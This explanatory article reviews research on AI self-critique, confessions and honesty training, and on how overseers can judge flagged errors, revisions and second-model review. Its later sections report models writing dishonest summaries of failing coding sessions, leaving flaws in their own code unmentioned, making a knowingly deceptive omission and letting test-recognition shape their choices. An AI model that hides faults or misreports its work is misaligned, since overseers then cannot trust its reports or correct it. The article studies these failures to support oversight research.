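### Whether the training makes models more honest

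Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic whose group has run similar experiments, says self-report training might work in two ways. It could correct a model that would otherwise lie, or it could create a separate place where the model reports honestly even if it would lie in an ordinary reply.

Marks thinks there is good evidence for the first, provided the training covers situations in which the model would originally have been dishonest. In his group's experiments, self-report training raised the average honesty rate from 27% to 52% across five settings that differed from the training examples. Three of those settings used models trained to lie. Li and colleagues' results are consistent with this condition. Before any training, GPT-4.1 was right 99% of the time about whether a simple answer was true, so training on the admissions alone had almost no dishonesty to correct. Training the model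 only to give some false answers lowered that figure to 72%, so the full training did have dishonesty to correct.

Marks is less convinced that a separate honest channel has worked yet. His group trained models to put honest reports between special tags, using several methods to set the reports apart from ordinary replies. None did better than training the whole model to be more honest and then asking it to use the tags. He still expects the idea to work eventually, because models often reveal things in their reasoning that they would conceal in a reply.

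Marks accepts that the reports improved in OpenAI's confessions work but doubts that greater honesty explains the improvement. The model had little apparent reason to lie in its confessions, and an analysis of failed confessions found no deliberate omissions before or after training. He suspects that the trained model is more thorough, or more willing to say that it did something wrong. He also doubts that a model without confession training would have started hiding its trick in the word-count experiment. Running the experiment without that training would test this.

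An overseer who wants a list of real errors benefits from greater thoroughness even if the model was honest all along. Whether the model became more thorough or more honest matters more when it has a reason to hide something, because a more thorough report might still leave out the most important fault. A greater readiness to confess is less useful because it would eventually produce more false confessions too.

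Marks would like researchers to test confessions in settings where an untrained model would lie. Some models that censor certain topics provide such a setting without special training. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) uses these models to test whether asking for a yes-or-no judgement or a confession can identify their untruthful answers. The best way of asking varied by model.

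*Split Personality Training* (2026) takes the idea of a separate channel further by putting the honest reporter in an *adapter*, a small set of extra weights that stays switched off while the main model works. Training the reporter therefore can't change how the main model does its tasks, whereas confession training and Li and colleagues' method alter the weights the model uses for everything.

Results on related methods give some reason for caution about how far this training will carry over to new situations. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, trained models to detect lies told by open models. On kinds of lies outside the training data, the trained detectors barely beat detectors that were only prompted, and larger prompted models often beat both.

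## Deciding how far to rely on a self-critique

People can use a self-critique in three ways. They can check the flagged parts of the answer themselves, have the model revise its answer whenever it raises a flag, or use the answer without checking it if there are no flags.

A critique may be good enough for one use and too unreliable for another. Suppose a teacher uses a model to calculate what to bill parents for a school trip. The model flags steps 2, 4 and 11 of its calculation, but the errors are at steps 4 and 9. A teacher who checks the flagged steps wastes a few minutes on steps 2 and 11 but finds the error at step 4. If the model revises its answer automatically, it may replace two correct steps with wrong ones. A teacher who assumes that the unflagged steps are correct will send out the wrong bill because of the error at step 9.

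| Use of the critique | Main risk | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| A person checks each flag | Time lost on invented flags | Precision on similar work |
| The model revises automatically | Correct answers become wrong | Answers repaired and answers spoiled |
| No flags counts as clearance | Missed errors go into use | Share of accepted answers that are wrong |

### How the frequency of errors matters

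In Tanveer's olympiad study, 48% of Gemini's answers were wrong. Gemini rejected about 85% of its wrong answers and 35% of its correct ones. The table applies the unrounded rejection rates to 1,000 answers and shows what would happen if the model made fewer errors.

| Share of answers that are wrong | Wrong answers rejected | Correct answers rejected | Share of rejected answers that are wrong | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers accepted | Share of accepted answers that are wrong |
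|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48% | 410 | 180 | 69% | 70 | 340 | 17% |
| 20% | 171 | 277 | 38% | 29 | 523 | 5% |
| 5% | 43 | 329 | 11% | 7 | 621 | 1% |

The last column comes from

$$\text{share of accepted answers that are wrong} = \frac{w(1-H)}{w(1-H) + (1-w)(1-F)},$$

where $w$ is the share of all answers that are wrong, $H$ is the hit rate and $F$ is the false-alarm rate.

When 48% of answers are wrong, most of the self-critique's rejections are correct, but about one in six of the answers it accepts is wrong, which is too many for most purposes. When 5% of answers are wrong, only about 1% of accepted answers are wrong, but nearly nine in ten rejections are mistaken.

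That 1% error rate among accepted answers is less impressive than it looks, because 95% of all the answers would have been right without any review. When this reviewer accepts an answer, the odds that it is wrong fall by a factor of about 4.5, however common errors are. An overseer who knows only that 99% of accepted answers are correct can't tell how much the review contributed.

To estimate the error rate among accepted answers, someone has to check a random sample of them, including answers the critique did not flag. The sample must be large when errors are rare. Finding no errors in a random sample of 300 accepted answers would give about 95% confidence that fewer than 1% are wrong.

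The table uses fixed hit and false-alarm rates, but real rates may shift with the kind of work. When a model rarely makes mistakes, most of those it does make may be ones it can't detect. Li proposes a version of this idea, the *error depth hypothesis*, in which stronger models make fewer errors but more of them come from misunderstanding the problem. Calculation mistakes made up 62% of GPT-3.5's errors but 22% of the errors made by DeepSeek, the most accurate of Li's three models. This evidence is thin because DeepSeek made just 30 errors and each model classified its own. Tan and colleagues' results support the idea better. Larger models repeated a greater share of their errors every time, and asking a model about such errors was a poor way to detect them.

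If the hit rate fell to 40% on work where 5% of answers are wrong, and the false-alarm rate stayed at 35%, then 4.6% of accepted answers would still be wrong, so the review would offer almost no protection.

*Reflection or Re-Generation?* (Tao, Friedland and colleagues, 2026) found that how selectively models revised their own wrong answers depended heavily on the task. On a multiple-choice maths task, five models changed their wrong answers roughly 3 to 21 times as often as their correct ones. When the models had to infer a film reviewer's score from the review, the ratio was only about 0.9 to 1.6. The layout of the request can matter too, since GPT-5 rated failing patches generously when they appeared in its own replies. An overseer should therefore measure how often a model changes wrong and correct answers on the same kind of work, and with the same prompt, as the self-critique they plan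 to rely on.

### Checking flags by hand

When a person checks the flags, low precision takes up their time but needn't do any other harm. If 5% of answers are wrong, the person would read 372 rejected answers to find 43 wrong ones, or nearly nine for each error. At ten minutes an answer, that is almost an hour and a half per error. Reading answers at random would take 20 readings per error, so even these flags more than halve the work. Whether checking them is worth the time depends on how much damage an undetected error would do.

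The person can save time by starting with the flags that the model labels most serious. In Song's experiment with planted errors, the model that had written the documents labeled 54.5% of its findings that matched a planted error "Major" or "Critical", compared with 28.2% of those that didn't. For reviewers from other developers, the figures were 70.0% and 54.7%, so their labels were less useful for sorting. Some of the unmatched findings may have been real errors that Song had not planted.

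Flags can also narrow what a person looks at. Someone who checks only the flagged steps will miss any error outside them, so the critique's hit rate limits how many errors they can catch.

### Letting the model revise

Automatic revision helps if the model repairs more wrong answers than it spoils correct ones. Let $r$ be the share of rejected wrong answers that revision repairs, and $s$ the share of rejected correct answers that it spoils. Then

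$$\text{change in accuracy} = wHr - (1-w)Fs.$$

In the olympiad study, $r$ was 9/41 and $s$ was 3/18, which raised Gemini's accuracy by 6 points. With the same rates but only 5% of answers wrong, revision would repair about 0.9% of all answers and spoil about 5.5%, so accuracy would fall from 95% to about 90.5%. Revision breaks even when about 24% of answers are wrong. This estimate is rough because it rests on nine repairs and three spoiled answers, but it shows that a procedure that helps on hard problems can lower accuracy on easy ones.

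A high hit rate doesn't guarantee many corrections, as GPT-3.5's results in Li's experiment showed. Allowing up to three rounds of checking and solving again raised GPT-3.5's correction rate from 27% to 68%. Claude 3 Haiku reached 61% and DeepSeek 20%. These figures are the best rates across the rounds, and Li tried this only on wrong solutions. A user who doesn't know which solutions are wrong would have to put the correct ones through the same process, and some of them would probably change.

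Tao and colleagues did include correct answers and compared models with people. In the maths task, each participant saw a question, a selected answer that might be wrong, and four lines of reasoning, and had to pick the one that led to that answer. In a second pass, the participant saw an earlier choice with its explanation and could keep or change the choice. In the self-revision condition, the earlier choice was the participant's own, but the prompt attributed it to "another annotator".

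The researchers also ran a version in which they told the models whether each answer was correct, without revealing the right one. The last column of the table shows the share of wrong answers that the models then corrected. A model that guessed among the other three choices would correct 33%.

| Participant | Accuracy before revision | Accuracy after revision | Wrong answers corrected when told they were wrong |
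|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 75.0% | 74.3% | 17.1% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 77.6% | 77.5% | 16.8% |
| GPT-4o | 80.1% | 78.7% | 33.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.9% | 81.5% | 37.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 94.8% | 95.3% | 41.3% |
| People (average) | 83.0% | 88.0% | Not tested |

The models changed a far larger share of their wrong answers than of their correct ones, but still gained almost nothing. This is because correct answers were much more common, and every change to one was a loss, while many changes to wrong answers produced another wrong answer. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 questions right, and a third of its changes to wrong answers succeed. If it changes 3 of the 80 correct answers, it has to change 9 of the 20 wrong ones to break even, which means changing wrong answers at 12 times the rate of correct ones.

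The people were crowdworkers without special expertise, and their first attempts were about as accurate as Claude's. They changed fewer answers than the models did, but a larger share of their changes helped. The models in the table are old, but Tao and colleagues report the same pattern for GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.2.

Telling the models which answers were right and which were wrong raised their accuracy by 1 to 7 points compared with ordinary self-revision. Much of this gain came from keeping correct answers, since the models kept at least 97% of them. Mistral and Llama corrected fewer wrong answers than guessing would have. Even a perfectly accurate reviewer would therefore have left most of the errors in place if it only marked answers right or wrong. The experiment doesn't show how well the models would have done with a description of the error.

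Revising the film review ratings raised the models' average squared error by 5% to 29%, while it lowered people's by 18%. Part of the problem was the instruction to agree or disagree with the earlier rating. When the researchers told the models to revise only if they could identify a specific error, the models made far fewer changes, and revision still made the ratings worse, but by less. Requiring a model to name an error before revising is a simple precaution, but the model can still invent one.

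Tao and colleagues' general explanation is that a model can't reduce its uncertainty about the right answer by looking at its own earlier answer, since that adds no outside information. This would be true of an ideal reasoner that had already drawn every conclusion from the question, but real models haven't. A maths problem contains everything needed to solve it, yet a model may fail at first and succeed with more calculation. Stav and colleagues found gains from a second look without any feedback, so the explanation can't hold for every model and task.

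### Reviewing repeatedly before accepting

Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, describe a more careful procedure for proofs. One model does all the work under different prompts and without tools:

1. The model writes a proof.
2. It reviews and improves the proof.
3. Acting as a verifier, it goes through the proof step by step and writes a list of issues, without trying to fix them.
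4. In an optional step, it reviews each reported issue and deletes those that aren't real.
5. It revises the proof using the remaining issues, then returns to step 3.
6. It accepts a proof only after five reviews in which the proof passes every time, and rejects a proof if serious issues keep appearing.

The verifier must classify each issue as a *critical error*, which is a false statement or a logical fallacy, or a *justification gap*, which is a step that may be true but lacks sufficient support. After a critical error, the verifier skips the steps that depend on it but still checks independent parts of the proof. After a gap, it treats the step as true and continues. These rules reduce the number of steps flagged only because they inherit an earlier mistake.

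If the model thinks an issue in the list is mistaken, the prompt encourages it to make that part of the proof clearer, as an author might after a referee misreads a paper.

Huang and Yang report that Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 and GPT-5 each solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad this way. MathArena, a group that tests models on mathematics competitions, separately found that the same models scored between 21% and 38% when each picked the best of its own 32 attempts. MathArena also tested the procedure with Gemini on a 2025 competition for university students, where it scored 94.5%, compared with 57.7% for Gemini alone.

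The procedure clearly produced better proofs, but we can't tell from the scores how much of the gain came from accurate flags. Extra reasoning probably also helped. Gemini almost always used up its limit of 32,768 reasoning tokens on the first attempt, and Huang and Yang included step 2 partly to give it more. They observed that the verifier rarely missed critical errors, and that the critical errors it reported almost always needed some revision. The verifier also reported gaps that mathematicians wouldn't consider gaps. Huang and Yang did not measure how often any of this happened.

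Step 4 is needed because false alarms accumulate over repeated reviews. Suppose a verifier rejects 85% of wrong proofs and 35% of correct ones, and the reviews are independent. A wrong proof would pass five reviews in a row about once in 13,000 attempts, but a correct proof would pass all five only 12% of the time. If deleting false issues cut the false-alarm rate to 5%, a correct proof would pass 77% of the time. The deletion step can also delete reports of real errors, so its effect on the hit rate needs to be measured.

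Reviews by the same model aren't independent, so five clean reviews are weaker evidence than this calculation suggests. In Dong's study of Python programs, eight readings by GPT-5.6-terra together flagged 30% of the defective programs, whereas eight independent readings with the same average hit rate would have flagged about 60%. Repetition helps with errors that a model sometimes notices. But if a model never notices the error in a tenth of its wrong proofs, at least that tenth will pass however many times it reviews them.

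### Bringing in a second model

A different model may notice some of the errors that the author keeps missing. Song tested this on the 30 documents and programs by Claude Opus 4.6, which contained 150 planted errors. Two reviews by Claude in fresh conversations found 64 of the errors. One review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 found 85, a statistically significant difference.

The benefit may have come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one. On the 29 pieces where every review succeeded, two reviews by GPT-5.4 found 76 of 145 errors and the mixed pair found 82, a difference that could be due to chance. An overseer with a budget for two reviews can't conclude from this that they should have the author do one of them.

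The size of the gain is also uncertain. Other combinations of Song's runs gave 45% to 57% for mixed pairs and 30% to 43% for pairs of Claude reviews, so the main comparison used one of the best results for each. Song's scoring program could also credit a finding that pointed to the right line but described the wrong problem.

The two models tended to miss the same errors. Claude's review found 56 of the errors and GPT-5.4's found 64. If their misses had been independent, they would have missed about 54 of the same errors, but they missed 65. This may be partly because some errors were hard for any reviewer to see.

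Song also cites an analysis by Kim and colleagues (2025) of more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, and larger, more accurate models made more similar errors. The questions were mostly multiple-choice, where some agreement occurs by chance. Still, if strong models increasingly make the same mistakes, agreement between two of them will become weaker evidence that an answer is right.

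The choice of second reviewer matters. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the cheapest model in the experiment, did no better overall than Claude reviewing its own work. With identical prompts, Claude scored higher than GPT-5.4 on code (an F1 of 40.7% against 29.8%) and lower on technical tutorials (24.5% against 40.7%), though Song didn't test whether these differences were significant. The outside reviewers also produced a new type of invented flag, reporting that features or tools didn't exist, apparently because the reviewers were unfamiliar with them.

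### Using self-critique to oversee a model

The first argument for using self-critique in oversight is that people can't closely read everything models produce, whereas a model can review every answer it writes. The model may also have information that the answer doesn't reveal, such as whether it ran a test or guessed the result. An overseer can check any problem the model reports, so the report can be useful even if the overseer doesn't trust the model. If critiques improve as models do, oversight could partly keep up with the work it covers.

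The main objection is that tests on accidental mistakes don't show that a model would report a fault it had an incentive to hide. A model gains nothing by hiding an accidental miscalculation, so its hit rate depends mostly on whether it detects the error. If it has taken a forbidden shortcut, it may identify exactly what is wrong and leave it out of the critique. A model could report 95% of its accidental mistakes and none of the faults it had an incentive to hide. Testing it on another thousand accidental mistakes would make the 95% estimate more precise but provide little evidence about the hidden faults.

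The objection that a model may conceal faults matters most when an overseer treats a critique that lists no errors as evidence that the answer is sound, because a model hiding a fault can produce the same critique. It matters less for reported errors that a person can check, since a well-grounded report is useful whatever the model's motives. Even then, a model could report several trivial errors and omit a serious one, which might leave the person checking them too confident in the rest of the answer.

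There is no particular reason to expect a model to conceal most everyday mistakes, so tests on honest errors are the right evidence for these. One intermediate case is a model trained to complete tasks, which may have some incentive to present a failure as a success. Its reports on failed work therefore give limited evidence about its honesty under pressure.

According to Digital Applied (2026), Anthropic's June 2026 system card describes a test in which models summarised a coding session with failing tests and missing features. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote dishonest summaries 65.2% of the time, compared with 4.6% for Claude Fable 5 and 3.7% for Claude Opus 4.8. The failures were already visible in the session, so the test measured whether the models would report them rather than their ability to find them.

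Another of Anthropic's results is closer to self-critique. Tokenfeed's *Claude learns to say I'm not sure and mean it* reports that Opus 4.8 left flaws in its own code unmentioned about a quarter as often as the model before it. The ratio alone isn't enough to decide how far to rely on the model, because a fall from 40% to 10% and a fall from 4% to 1% would both fit it but leave very different numbers of unreported flaws. Neither this ratio nor the summary scores measure how the models describe sound work. A model that described every session as a failure would never write a falsely favourable summary, so an overseer would also want to know how often the models reported flaws that weren't there.

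A model may notice a problem and not report it. The blog post *Claude Opus 4.5 system card* (2025) discusses a case in which the model appeared to recognise that an omission was deceptive and made it anyway. Rewarding confessions separately from the work is one attempt to remove the incentive to hide things, but Marks points out that researchers still need to test it in settings where an untrained model would lie.

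Those tests have their own weakness, because a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. The LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses figures from Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the transcripts from an automated audit, a judge model found internal evidence that Mythos treated the situation as a test and let that shape a substantive choice. The figure for Claude Opus 5.5 was 36%. As cheema argues, these figures don't show how much the models' behaviour changed, or in which direction. The audit also didn't test self-critique, but it gives a reason to doubt that rates of honest reporting in tests will carry over unchanged to ordinary use.

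Random checks of accepted answers don't depend on the model reporting its own faults, but they are unlikely to find a rare fault. If a model hides a fault in one answer out of a thousand, a random sample of 300 has about a 26% chance of including at least one, and the person checking still has to recognise it. Where a single hidden fault could do serious harm, an overseer needs to check every answer without relying on the model's own account, for example by running tests that the model can't alter.
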